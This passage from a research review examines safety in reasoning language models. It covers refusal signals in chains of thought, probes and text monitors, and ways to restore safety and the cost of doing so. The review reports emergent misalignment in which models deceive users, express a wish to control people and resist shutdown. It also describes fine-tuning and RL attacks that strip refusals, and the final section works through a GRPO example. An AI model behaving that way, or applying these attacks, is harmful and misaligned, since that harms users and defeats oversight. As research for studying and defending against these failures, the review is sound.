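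How a model learns to reason therefore seems to matter more than whether it does. This also fits well with self-jailbreaking, because looking for confirmation of a first guess is similar to looking for an innocent reading of a request the model is already inclined to answer. A model could learn this habit from mathematics and apply it to harmful requests without having seen the phrases it uses there.

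### Is the outcome decided at the first token?

In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) place the failure at the very start of the reasoning chain, extending the idea of shallow safety alignment to models that reason before answering. They compared three DeepSeek distilled models with chat models from the same families, using a refusal score S_t = (1/L) Σ h_{l,t} · v_l, which averages over all L layers how far the activation at token t points in a refusal direction.

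While the models read a harmful request, the two groups' scores partly matched. The distilled models' scores then dropped sharply at the first token the models wrote, which was nearly always "Okay" or "Alright".

Changing the first token changes the answer, as it should if that token decides the outcome. Forcing the chain to start with the word "Safety" cut the ASR on StrongREJECT from 49.2% to 20.1% in the 7B model and from 37.4% to 4.5% in the 8B model. Longer phrases were not consistently better. Pushing the activations toward refusal at the first token alone brought the ASR to 15.0% in the 7B model and 7.4% in the 8B model.

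Other results in the paper count against a strict version of this account. Chains that end in refusal also tend to begin with "Okay", so that opening alone cannot determine whether the model refuses. The 8B model shows a similar drop on harmless requests. Relative to the scores, the gap between distilled and chat models widened by 189% at the first token for the 8B model but by only 20% for the 7B model. Every opening phrase that Yang and colleagues tested mentions safety, so the gains may come from reminding the model to consider safety in the reasoning that follows.

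In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) locate the failure at the end of the chain of thought rather than the start, in two of the same distilled models. They trained a classifier to predict refusal from activations and applied it at every token. The predicted chance of refusal rose during the thinking, stayed high, then fell sharply at the last few tokens, which form a fixed marker that closes the thinking. Safer reasoning models showed little or no drop. Some attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, pushed the predicted chance of refusal down at that point. Disabling 3% of the heads brought the ASR below 10%.

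Both findings could be true if the refusal signal drops at the start, recovers during the chain and drops again at the end. The teams also measured refusal differently. But a signal that stays high until the final tokens is hard to reconcile with a decision at the first token, or with excuses steadily weakening refusal. Yin and colleagues found that cutting the thinking short made the drop smaller and refusals more frequent, so the chain contributes in some way. Nobody has yet run all these measurements on the same models and requests, which would be needed to find out where refusal fails.

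### Can activations predict an unsafe answer before the model gives it?

Many unsafe answers follow a chain of thought that contains no excuse for complying, so a monitor that reads only the chain may miss them. Early tests suggested that monitoring the model's activations works much better, but this advantage shrinks or disappears in stricter tests.

Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, cut off chains of thought after each sentence, had the model answer from that point, and recorded whether the answer was safe. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict the answer's safety from the activation at the last token of the partial chain. The table compares the probe's results on StrongREJECT with those of the best monitor that read the chain as text. F1 combines the share of safe answers a monitor finds with the share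 of its safe predictions that are correct. PR-AUC measures how well the monitor ranks the answers across all cutoffs. Higher is better for both.

| | s1.1-7B | DeepSeek distilled Qwen-7B | DeepSeek distilled Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1, probe | 69.1 | 56.3 | 58.0 |
| F1, best text monitor | 52.1 | 44.0 | 52.4 |
| PR-AUC, probe | 73.3 | 52.7 | 54.2 |
| PR-AUC, best text monitor | 58.7 | 53.2 | 61.1 |

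The probe is clearly ahead for s1.1-7B. For the two distilled models, it leads on F1 but not on PR-AUC, so part of its F1 lead may come from a better choice of cutoff. In a smaller test, the probe, trained on 100 examples, beat both GPT-4.1 and seven graduate students. The students who had studied the labeled examples did worse than those who had not, apparently because they focused on irrelevant features such as the length of the chain.

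The probe could also predict the outcome before the chain of thought ended. Its F1 was about 50 before the chain began and rose steadily to between 75 and 80 at the end. Chan and colleagues estimate that the probe needs about half the chain to predict reliably. This fits the two-part explanation, because the request alone predicts a good deal about the answer and the reasoning then improves the prediction. The team cautions that the link between activations and answers may be only a correlation.

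In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) tested monitors on seven reasoning models, including newer Qwen3 and Gemma 4 models. They scored the monitors by AUROC, the chance that a monitor ranks a random harmful case above a random safe one. Guessing scores 50%. Probes that combined activations from the whole chain of thought averaged about 92%, while probes that read only one token averaged 72%. Language models that read the chain of thought scored between 66% and 88%.

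Probes trained only to detect harmful content did nearly as well as probes trained on the model's own answers. Much of the score may therefore come from recognizing a harmful topic rather than predicting the model's behavior. The most important cases are harmful answers that follow a safe-looking chain of thought, which made up 3–12% of the samples. The probes caught only about 40% of these at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

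A stricter test compares different answers to the same request, so recognizing the topic doesn't help. In *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026), the best probe reached an AUROC of 69.6% on this test, and a monitor that read the written chain of thought did as well or better. The probe had to read the activations of a separate model as it processed the chain, so a probe on the original model might do better. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026), text classifiers also matched probes on reasoning about security vulnerabilities, but the task was to detect whether a reasoning step was present in the text, which favors text classifiers.

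Developers can also make unsafe answers easier to predict through further training. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that such training improved predictions from both the written chain of thought and the activations on all three benchmarks it used.

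## Can safety be kept or restored during reasoning training, and at what cost?

A developer can usually restore most of the safety that reasoning training removes, sometimes with a handful of examples. Studies disagree on how much reasoning ability the model loses in the process, with estimates ranging from none to more than the reasoning training had added. Many of the repaired models also refuse harmless requests, though several studies did not measure this.

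### The safety tax

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) named the problem in *Safety Tax*. They used SFT to train three reasoning models, which other teams had built from the same 32B Qwen chat model, on 1,000 safety examples each. They used two datasets. DirectRefusal pairs every harmful request with the same short thought and a refusal, while SafeChain has long chains of thought written by a DeepSeek reasoning model.

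The table shows results for one of the three, s1.1-32B. Reasoning is the average accuracy on competition mathematics (AIME), other mathematics problems (MATH-500) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA). The last column is the share of 1,000 harmful requests that got a harmful answer, according to an automated classifier.

| Stage | Reasoning | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 40.8% | 16.7% |
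| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers but left the model worse at reasoning than the chat model it came from. SafeChain lowered the model's reasoning score by 7 points and left it almost twice as harmful as the chat model.

DirectRefusal lowered GPQA scores by about 15 points on the other two models. SafeChain lowered the score of DeepSeek's distilled 32B model by only 1 point. It lowered the score of the third model, LIMO-32B, by 8 points and did not make it safer (29.5% harmful answers before, 30.5% after). Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. They also guessed that DeepSeek's model lost little because a related model had written SafeChain, and much of the later work tests this guess.

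### A small set of safety reasoning

Mixing safety reasoning into the reasoning data avoids a separate safety stage. Yong and Bach did this with 50 examples, which restored safety in s1.1-7B with no loss in mathematics or science. The method requires running the reasoning training again, so anyone who starts from a finished reasoning model has to add safety afterwards.

Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *STAR-1*, built a dataset for making reasoning models safer. They collected about 41,000 harmful requests from 18 sources and sorted them into eight categories, each with a written policy on what to refuse and how to respond. DeepSeek-R1 received each request with its policy and wrote a chain of thought and an answer. GPT-4o graded the results for safety, use of the right rules and sound reasoning. Only 2,368 got full marks on all three, and the team cut these to a balanced set of 1,000.

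Training five DeepSeek distilled models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, on this set raised the average share of safe responses to harmful requests from 54% to 94%. Average accuracy on five reasoning tests fell by 1.1 points, with changes ranging from a 3-point loss for the 7B model to a 1.3-point gain for the 32B model. On the two smallest models, training on 40,000 SafeChain examples brought the share of safe responses to only about 71%.

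Removing the chains of thought from the safety data and keeping only the final answers lowered the safety rate of three distilled models by 18.5 points on average. Ordinary chat models did slightly better without the chains, which suggests that safety data works best when it looks like what the model already writes.

The main drawback was over-refusal. Two of the trained models answered only 69% of the harmless XSTest prompts. Adding 915 harmless requests that resembled the harmful ones raised this to 78% but lowered the safety rate from 94.0% to 90.3%.

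The loss in reasoning is not small for every model. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, trained s1.1-7B on the same 1,000 examples, and its average reasoning accuracy fell from 57.8% to 40.7%. Their training changed the weights in larger steps, which may explain part of the gap. The s1.1 models also learned to reason from only about 1,000 solutions, and LIMO from 817, so a safety set of similar size may easily disturb what they learned. Two of the three models in the original safety tax experiment may therefore have been unusually fragile.

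### Safety data in the model's own words

Xie and colleagues suspected that the damage came from training a model on text unlike its own. Their remedy has three steps:

1. The model that needs safety training rewrites each chain of thought and each answer from an existing safety dataset in its own words.
2. A filter rejects rewrites that run too long or that comment on the rewriting task, and puts the original text back in their place.
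3. The model trains on the result with ordinary SFT.

One study applied safety training to s1.1-7B with DirectRefusal, STAR-1 and R1-ACT, a dataset whose reasoning chains follow a fixed three-step structure. Before this training, the model's reasoning accuracy was 57.8% and it responded safely to 38.3% of harmful requests.

| Safety data | Reasoning, original data | Reasoning, rewritten data | Safe, original data | Safe, rewritten data |
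|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

Rewriting recovered a lot of reasoning ability with little loss of safety, but the model still lost at least 9 points. In a further test with 600 DirectRefusal examples, accuracy rose from 29.0% with none rewritten to 66.4% with all rewritten. The gains were largest for the two datasets with formulaic chains and small for STAR-1, so some of the benefit may come from breaking up a repeated template rather than from matching the model's style.

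The team also tried the rewritten DirectRefusal data with a form of LoRA, which changes the model less than full fine-tuning. The model then responded safely to 98.7% of harmful requests, with a reasoning accuracy of 59.2%, slightly higher than before safety training. This is good evidence that the tax is avoidable, but it does not show that rewriting the data was the reason, because the comparison run with the original data seems to have had no effect. All three safety scores from that run were identical to those of the model before safety training.

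Training on just ten examples from any of the three original datasets raised the share of safe responses to between 88% and 98%. But ten examples mostly teach the model to refuse. s1.1-7B answered all the harmless XSTest prompts before this training, but failed to answer about 70% of them after training on ten STAR-1 examples. With the full STAR-1 or DirectRefusal set it failed on about half, and with the full R1-ACT set, which includes harmless requests, on 19%. Xie and colleagues reported over-refusal only for the original datasets, so how rewriting them affects over-refusal is unknown.

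### Preventing the loss during reasoning training

Another approach is to stop safety from drifting while the model learns to reason. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, add a term to the training objective for this purpose. They first find a safety direction s_ℓ at each layer ℓ, much as Yong and Bach found their compliance direction, from refusals of 520 harmful requests and compliant answers to the same requests. During reasoning training, they measure how far the activations h_ℓ have moved along that direction:

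d_ℓ = (h_ℓ of the model in training − h_ℓ of the original model) · s_ℓ

The training objective is then

L = L_reasoning + γ × (1/|M|) × Σ d_ℓ², summed over the layers ℓ in M,

where L_reasoning is the usual SFT objective, γ sets the strength of the penalty and M is a chosen set of layers. The penalty limits movement of the activations in one direction and does not restrict the weights directly. For M, the team chose layers where training changed the activations more on harmful requests than on harmless ones. In the 3B Qwen2.5 model, penalizing seven layers was not enough because the drift persisted in later ones, so they extended the penalty to 14.

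Ordinary reasoning training raised the share of harmful answers from 10.0% to 20.3% in the 3B model and from 13.3% to 25.3% in the 7B model. With the penalty, the shares were 10.0% and 11.3%. The only safety training examples the method needs are the 520 pairs that define the direction.

The evidence on reasoning is weaker. The penalized models scored 3 to 4 points lower on GPQA than the models with ordinary reasoning training, and they also scored below the original chat models. Ordinary training had barely improved reasoning, so there was little gain to preserve. In the 7B model, the penalty worked partly by making the model write long chains of thought less often. Zhu and colleagues also used the same 300 harmful requests to choose the layers and to measure harmful answers, and they did not measure over-refusal.

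The failed attempts to reproduce the safety loss may be more informative. The same kind of training did not increase harmful answers in Gemma 3 4B, Ministral 3 3B or Qwen2.5 14B. In two runs, the Qwen model gained 6 and 8 points on GPQA while its rate of harmful answers fell slightly from 7.0%. Its competition mathematics scores were mixed. Reasoning can therefore improve in some respects without a loss of safety.

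### Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards

The remedies so far use SFT. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, use RL instead. After a warm-up on 100 safety-reasoning examples, the model answers harmful requests and GPT-4o gives it four rewards:

- the chain of thought assesses whether the request is harmful;
- neither the chain nor the answer contains harmful content;
- the chain and the answer agree;
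- the answer offers safe, useful advice along with the refusal.

The team calls these rewards verifiable because the grader uses guidelines that another language model wrote for each request. This grading is more specific than one overall safety score, but it still depends on a model's judgment. For the mathematics and coding problems in the same training run, a program can check the answers.

Each update combines a safety gradient g_s and a reasoning gradient g_r, the directions of weight change that serve the two goals. When they conflict, the method removes the part of the safety update that works against reasoning:

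g̃_s = g_s − [min(0, ⟨g_s, g_r⟩) / ‖g_r‖²] × g_r

If the inner product ⟨g_s, g_r⟩ is positive or zero, this step changes nothing. The protection is exact only for very small updates. In a test, accuracy on MATH-500 was 93.1% with the step and 90.6% without it, a small benefit.

For DeepSeek's distilled 7B model, the share of safe responses on WildJailbreak rose from 53.2% to 98.4%. Average accuracy on five general tests fell only from 65.5% to 64.8%, but accuracy on one of them, the coding test LiveCodeBench, fell from 39.8% to 33.7%. The claim that the method effectively eliminates the safety tax is therefore too strong. The team also trained the full 671B DeepSeek-R1, whose accuracy on a broad knowledge test fell from 86.6% to 85.3%.

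The 7B model's refusal rate on harmless prompts, averaged over three test sets, initially rose from 5% to 48%. Adding harmless prompts with their own rewards to the training lowered it to 22%, compared with 35% for STAR-1, while safety stayed at about 96%. The 98.4% safety figure comes from the version trained without those added prompts, and the reasoning scores appear to as well, so a developer is unlikely to get all the best figures from one model.

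### Grading the answer and the chain separately

Before its safety training, DeepSeek-R1 gave safe answers to 94.6% of the requests in one benchmark, but only 38.0% of its responses passed the benchmark's check on the safety reasoning in the chain of thought. If an evaluation scores only the answers, an attempt to restore safety may therefore look complete but leave much of the reasoning unsafe.

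Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, graded the reasoning chain and the answer separately. Their first measure counts only harmful answers. Their second counts a response as unsafe if either the chain or the answer gives real help with the harmful request. For the third, a judge reads the whole response at once.

They also recorded how often the model reached an answer. VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, reached an answer for only 63.8% of one set of harmful requests, and 18.3% of those answers were unsafe. Counting the missing answers as safe would have lowered the unsafe rate to 11.7%, but in those cases the model had run out of space, not refused.

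Switching on the chain of thought in four small Qwen3 models raised the unsafe rate by 2 to 9 percentage points when the judge saw only the answers, and by 5 to 13 points when unsafe content in either the chain of thought or the answer counted. The increase in unsafe answers was not statistically significant for the largest model, at 8B.

The team also tested the 7B OLMo 3 models, whose developers published checkpoints from each stage of training. On one benchmark, the pretrained model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of harmful requests, the final chat model to 3.9% and the final reasoning model to 7.6%. On another, the rates were 9.8% for the chat model and 15.3% for the reasoning model. The chat and reasoning branches used different training data, so reasoning may not have caused the gap. Still, a reasoning model can be far safer than its pretrained base and only a few percentage points less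 safe than its chat counterpart.

To restore safety, Latif and colleagues used evolution strategies. At each step, they made 30 copies of the model with small random changes to the weights, scored the copies' answers, and moved the weights toward the changes that scored best. A second term pulled the weights back toward their starting values θ_base:

θ_next = θ + αĝ − αλ(θ − θ_base)

Here ĝ is the direction the scores favored, α is the step size and λ is the strength of the pull. For harmful requests, the answer counted for 75% of the score and the chain for 25%. For harmless requests, the score rewarded helpfulness. Training included a safety instruction, but the tests omitted it because users of an open model may not supply one.

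Training on only 30 prompts, with a pull toward the starting weights, cut VibeThinker-3B's unsafe rate from 15.4% to 9.9%, close to the 10.5% of the chat model it came from. Accuracy on 200 mathematics problems fell from 93.0% to 92.5%. Without the pull, the unsafe rate was 13.8%, so staying close to the original model seems to help.

This evidence is promising but limited. It comes from one model and one training run, the same Claude model graded both training and testing, and the team had checked earlier versions on the test prompts. They did not measure over-refusal on a separate test, which they say is necessary.

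### Is the tax unavoidable?

*ThinkSafe* (2026) provides the most useful comparison for this question. In it, Lee, Park and colleagues tested several remedies on the same seven models with LoRA. Their own method uses no outside teacher. They put an instruction to refuse in front of each harmful request, and the model writes its own safety reasoning and refusal. It answers harmless requests as usual. A classifier discards unsafe responses, and the model trains on the rest without the instruction.

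The table shows two of the models. "Harmful" is the average share of harmful responses on three benchmarks, "over-refusal" is the share of harmless XSTest prompts the model refused, and "reasoning" is the average accuracy on four tests.

| | DeepSeek distilled 8B: harmful | Over-refusal | Reasoning | Qwen3-8B: harmful | Over-refusal | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 52.0% | 0.4% | 67.7% | 26.0% | 0.4% | 76.1% |
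| DirectRefusal | 21.9% | 50.0% | 62.9% | 18.1% | 37.6% | 78.0% |
| SafeChain | 44.4% | 1.6% | 64.1% | 38.9% | 1.2% | 78.7% |
| STAR-1 | 14.1% | 12.0% | 64.5% | 18.3% | 6.8% | 78.6% |
| ThinkSafe | 24.9% | 1.6% | 67.6% | 5.6% | 1.2% | 78.4% |

Safety training did not reduce Qwen3-8B's reasoning accuracy under any method, even DirectRefusal. The DeepSeek model lost 3 to 5 points when trained on outside data and almost none when trained on data it generated itself, though the outside dataset STAR-1 made it safer. Across all seven models, ThinkSafe changed reasoning accuracy by between −1.0 and +3.5 points and never raised over-refusal by more than 2 points. The same classifier filtered the training data and graded responses for harm, which probably inflates ThinkSafe's safety scores but does not affect the reasoning or over-refusal results.

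Poorly matched data explains only part of the loss in reasoning accuracy. Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning accuracy fell by 22.6 points when it was trained on data generated by DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B model, although the two models are about the same size. The DeepSeek model is a weaker reasoner, so Qwen may simply have copied worse reasoning. Training on STAR-1 did not reduce Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning accuracy, even though STAR-1's text was much less predictable to the model than its own (a perplexity of 7.35 against 1.55, where higher means less predictable).

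The large early losses therefore look avoidable. They came from formulaic or badly matched data, large weight changes, and probably models whose reasoning was already fragile. Huang and colleagues measured the cost of one way of adding safety, and a developer who uses the model's own reasoning and small updates can expect to lose little or nothing on standard tests. This holds best for models of up to 8 billion parameters that had safety training before they learned to reason, because ThinkSafe draws on what the model already knows about harm. Whether the restored safety lasts through the next round of fine-tuning is a separate question.

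## Does safety taught as reasoning survive later fine-tuning?

Safety taught as reasoning probably survives later fine-tuning somewhat better than memorized refusals do when the new data are harmless. When the data are harmful, a reasoning model's safety can collapse as completely as a chat model's. Very few studies have tested this directly by fine-tuning two matching models on the same new data, one trained to reason about safety and one trained only to refuse, and comparing them before and after. Most of the evidence comes from chat models, or from reasoning models that were never trained to reason about safety.

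### Teaching the rules themselves

The method goes back to OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), which describes how the company trained its o-series reasoning models:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. The model receives prompts along with the text of the relevant safety rules, and writes chains of thought that refer to those rules. A grader that knows the rules filters the results.
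3. OpenAI deletes the rules from the prompts and trains the model on the remaining text with SFT, so the model has to recall the rules by itself.
4. In a final RL stage, the same grader scores the model's answers.

Earlier methods used written rules only to label training examples, so the model had to infer the rules from the labels. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user hides a request for untraceable payments in a simple cipher. The model decodes it, notices the trick, recalls the rule against helping with wrongdoing and refuses. OpenAI reports that its o1 model resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o and also refused fewer harmless prompts. Those tests changed the prompt but not the weights, so they don't show whether the safety training survives later fine-tuning. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the open datasets SafeChain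 and STAR-1 follow a similar strategy.

### Why it might last, and why it might not

Fine-tuning can easily remove a refusal that depends on its first few words. Safety reasoning spans many more tokens and depends on what the request says, so a small change to the opening of the response should weaken it less.

Some evidence from inside the models supports this. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained three pretrained models on safety data with and without reasoning chains. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, the refusal signal peaked in the middle layers after plain SFT, but rose gradually through the network when the data included reasoning. A signal spread over many layers ought to be harder to remove. But in the reasoning-trained Llama model, a single block near the end dominated refusals, and 45.3% of one set of jailbreaks succeeded, hardly fewer than the 47.8%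 after plain SFT.

*SaRO* (2025) finds that safety reasoning works mainly because the model thinks more while it writes, and that its internal representations don't separate harmful requests from harmless ones any more clearly. If so, the protection depends on the model continuing to reason about safety, which it could do less after fine-tuning that teaches it to reason about other things.

The older, unsafe behavior also seems to stay in the model. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, taught safety reasoning to six chat models using chains of thought from seven reasoning models. They sampled eight answers to each harmful request. For many requests that got an unsafe answer, most of the other answers were safe, and the unsafe answers still tended to contain reasoning. Unsafe answers were also closer to what the model would have written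 before the safety training. Picking the answer least like the old model's lowered the ASR by a relative 28–35% but somewhat reduced general ability. The tendency persisted after a further round of RL for safety. Such a model may need little new training to become unsafe again, though the study did not test that.

### Training on harmful answers

In early 2025, Xu, Gardiner and Belguith (*The Dark Deep Side of DeepSeek*) used supervised fine-tuning to train DeepSeek's distilled Llama-8B model on a few hundred harmful answers. They then tested it on 100 harmful requests and read the answers themselves, because an automated judge had missed too many harmful ones. The attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. The same attack raised it from 8% to 78% for Mistral-7B, a chat model with no chain of thought.

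The gap between 96% and 78% is weak evidence of which model had the stronger safety training. Mistral's remaining failures were mostly irrelevant answers to questions that were too hard for it. The reasoning model broke such questions down and answered them, so its reasoning made it more useful to an attacker once it was compromised. The 2% starting figure also looks low, since Lee and colleagues measured 52% harmful responses from the same model on other benchmarks.

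Before the attack, the model usually recognized the harm early in its chain of thought, or began to help and then reversed itself. Afterwards it rarely considered safety, and when it did, later steps overrode the concern. In some chains the model took on a profession, such as biomedical researcher, and reasoned as that expert would. The attack data paired requests with harmful answers and contained no worked-out reasoning, so training on answers alone was enough to change the model's reasoning.

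Xu and colleagues call their results preliminary. More importantly for this question, DeepSeek had not put the model through deliberative alignment. The attack shows that the ability to reason does not protect a model's safety, but a model trained on explicit rules might hold out for longer. (An attacker can also use reinforcement learning, which needs no example answers.)

### When narrow training spreads

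Fine-tuning data can be harmful without containing openly harmful requests. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behavior, such as careless medical advice, starts to behave badly in general. *Thought Crime* (Chua et al., 2025) tested whether this happens to reasoning models by fine-tuning them with the chain of thought switched off, then switching it back on for the tests. The models became broadly misaligned. They gave deceptive answers, expressed a wish to control people and resisted being shut down.

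Some chains of thought openly planned to deceive the user. Others gave innocent-sounding justifications, such as claiming that a dangerous dose of sleeping pills is safe, and monitors that read the chains often missed these. Models built to misbehave only when a trigger was present could often describe that trigger. A chain of thought can therefore reveal this kind of damage, but a harmless-looking chain is poor evidence that there is none. The reasoning also didn't correct the answers, even though the fine-tuning had never trained on it directly.

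Researchers disagree about the cause of emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, attributes it to features inside the model that represent a persona. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) argues that the effect differs fundamentally from a change of persona. It finds that the fine-tuned model behaves worse on test prompts that are closer to the fine-tuning data in the original model's internal representation (an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and bad behavior). If this explanation is right, safety reasoning should survive best on subjects far from the fine-tuning data.

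The damage may be shallow in either case. In OpenAI's experiments, training on about 200 benign examples suppressed the misalignment that training on insecure code had caused.

### Training on harmless data

The closest test of whether safety reasoning survives benign fine-tuning uses chat models. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (Zhang, Abdullah et al., 2026) compared fixed refusals with answers that explain why the particular request is harmful. These explanations resemble safety reasoning in content, but they are part of the answer, with no separate chain of thought. The team trained three pretrained models on 9,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful ones, then on 10,000 more ordinary instructions. The table gives the share of harmful answers before and after that last step.

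| Model | Fixed refusals: before | After | Explanations: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.3% | 74.8% | 28.8% | 58.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.9% | 86.5% | 10.5% | 70.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.9% | 79.8% | 35.1% | 60.6% |

Models trained on explanations were safer both before and after the later fine-tuning, but much of the gap existed beforehand. Only Llama lost clearly less safety when trained on explanations, with harmfulness rising 26 points rather than 38. Qwen lost slightly more with explanations than without. Neither method worked well, as every model ended up giving harmful answers to most requests.

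Llama's advantage also appeared with different data. After training on school mathematics, its refusal rate fell from 60.6% to 16.2% with fixed refusals, and from 67.7% to 34.2% with explanations. It kept about a quarter of its refusals in the first case and half in the second.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to how unusual a fixed refusal is. The model has to map thousands of different requests to one sentence that it would otherwise be unlikely to write. It learns this quickly, as it does an arbitrary unrelated sentence, and loses it easily. For the same harmful requests, the gradient at the model's output layer had a size of 58.6 for a fixed refusal, 54.4 for an arbitrary sentence and 7.3 for an explanation. Explanations require less change because they are close to what the model would write anyway.

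The evidence for this mechanism is suggestive. Within each model, safety data that was less predictable to the original model was associated with larger later losses of safety (correlations of 0.49 to 0.67), but the correlation was only 0.28 across all models pooled. Explanations were also much longer than fixed refusals, and the experiments do not separate the effect of length from those of predictability and relevance to the request. If the account is right, safety reasoning that a model writes in its own words, as in ThinkSafe, should last longer than reasoning borrowed from another model, a prediction worth testing directly.

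The amount of safety training matters too. *LoX* (Perin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained copies of Llama-2-7B on between 22,500 and 65,600 safety examples, then on school mathematics. Afterwards, the attack success rate was 33% for the copy given the fewest safety examples and 15% for the copy given the most. A fair comparison between safety reasoning and plain refusals would need to use the same amount of safety training for both.

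### Safety beyond the first tokens

Another way to make safety last is to extend it past the opening of the answer. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* that ordinary training leaves later tokens undertrained, because early tokens influence everything after them and so receive a stronger training signal. They identify undertrained tokens as those that the pretrained model rates as more likely than the safety-trained model does. Most of these are punctuation and formatting.

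Penalizing those tokens while Llama-3.1-8B wrote its answers cut the success of attacks that plant a harmful opening from 47.5% to 0.2%. The team then built the penalty into training, together with a teacher whose scores for each next token are

teacher = 1.2 × safety-trained model − 0.2 × pretrained model

This exaggerates whatever the original safety training had changed, and the student learns to match it.

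Bach and colleagues tested the method before and after benign fine-tuning on Dolly. The figures below are the harmfulness rates they reported, in percent, where lower is safer.

| Model | Fine-tuned, no protection | Method applied before fine-tuning | Method applied after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.3–25.5 | 12.3 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.7 | 13.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.7 | 4.7 | not reported |

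Deepening safety before fine-tuning roughly halved the safety loss, while repairing it afterwards removed nearly all of the loss. The Qwen3 row is the closest result here to a before-and-after test on a reasoning model, though the protection Qwen3 received was not safety reasoning. The repair also restored most of Qwen2.5's lost mathematics score, probably partly because it included training on problems from the same mathematics set.

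Repair did not make the models robust in general. Planted openings still worked 44.5% of the time on a repaired model, about the same as the 47.4% before any fine-tuning. Deeper safety training does not always help either. Zhang's team trained models on answers that start harmfully and then turn safe. With fixed refusals, this made Qwen2.5 and Llama less safe from the outset, and Llama's rate of harmful answers rose from 41.9% to 77.4%. The difference may arise because these were pretrained models learning safety for the first time, while Bach's team started from chat models that already refused.

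### Reasoning lost and reasoning ignored

Fine-tuning can stop a model from thinking about safety, or it can reduce how much that thinking influences the answer. The attack on the distilled DeepSeek model mostly had the first effect, since safety thoughts became rare.

Bach and colleagues' experiment on Qwen3-8B, which used planted openings rather than later fine-tuning, shows that a model can reason about safety without the reasoning influencing its response. Before the deeper safety training, the model reasoned about safety in 145 of 384 responses, but 136 of those were still harmful. After the training, it reasoned about safety in 231 responses, and 196 of those were safe. The training produced somewhat more safety reasoning, but the larger change was that this reasoning now usually led to a safe response.

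A model's ability to recognize harm can survive harmful fine-tuning. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) examined three code-writing models that complied with most harmful requests after such fine-tuning. A linear probe on their activations could still tell harmful from harmless requests, with an AUROC above 97% in the late layers. This is a much weaker ability than reasoning about rules, but it means a repair does not have to teach the model from scratch what harm is.

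This may be why small repairs work. Yin and colleagues found that refusal signals collapse at the end of the chain of thought in some reasoning models, and they used that collapse to choose training data. They measured the gap between the refusal signal during the thinking and at its last step, then trained only on the examples with the largest gap. Training on these examples, 1.7% of the full safety dataset, gave about the same safety as training on all of it.

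A developer checking a fine-tuned model can more easily detect that it ignores its safety reasoning than that it has stopped reasoning about safety. Ignored reasoning visibly contradicts the answer, as when the chain of thought calls a request illegal and the model fulfills it anyway. If the model no longer reasons about safety, there is no such contradiction to find, so the developer has to judge the answers directly.

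## What changes when the attacker uses reinforcement learning?

An attacker who uses reinforcement learning needs no harmful example answers, because the model writes its own answers and the attacker only has to score them. In published experiments, 64 harmful requests were enough to remove a model's safety training, and in one study a single request was. The attacked models usually kept more of their ability than models attacked with SFT. The evidence that RL also makes models more willing to help with harm than SFT does is weaker, because the gap is modest and depends on the judge.

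### How a score becomes training

Most of this work uses GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced to make a small model better at mathematics. For each request x, the model writes a group of G answers y_1 to y_G, and a scorer gives each answer a reward r_i. The advantage of an answer measures how it compares with the rest of its group:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

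Training then changes the weights to increase the average of A_i × log p(y_i | x). This makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. Older RL methods usually needed a second model, as large as the one being trained, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group average instead, which makes it much simpler to run.

Suppose a model writes four answers to a harmful request. Three refuse and one complies, and the scorer gives 1 for complying and 0 for refusing. The rewards have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433, so each refusal gets an advantage of (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58 and the complying answer gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73. The update makes refusing somewhat less likely and complying much more likely, so more answers in the next group will probably comply.

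If all four answers refuse, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from that request. The attack therefore depends on some variation in the model's behavior, though a little is enough. A model that complies 1% of the time will comply at least once in about 4% of groups of four, so two or three groups in every 64 would give it something to learn from. A single complying answer in a group of G gets an advantage of √(G − 1), so training pushes harder toward complying answers when they are rarer in their group.

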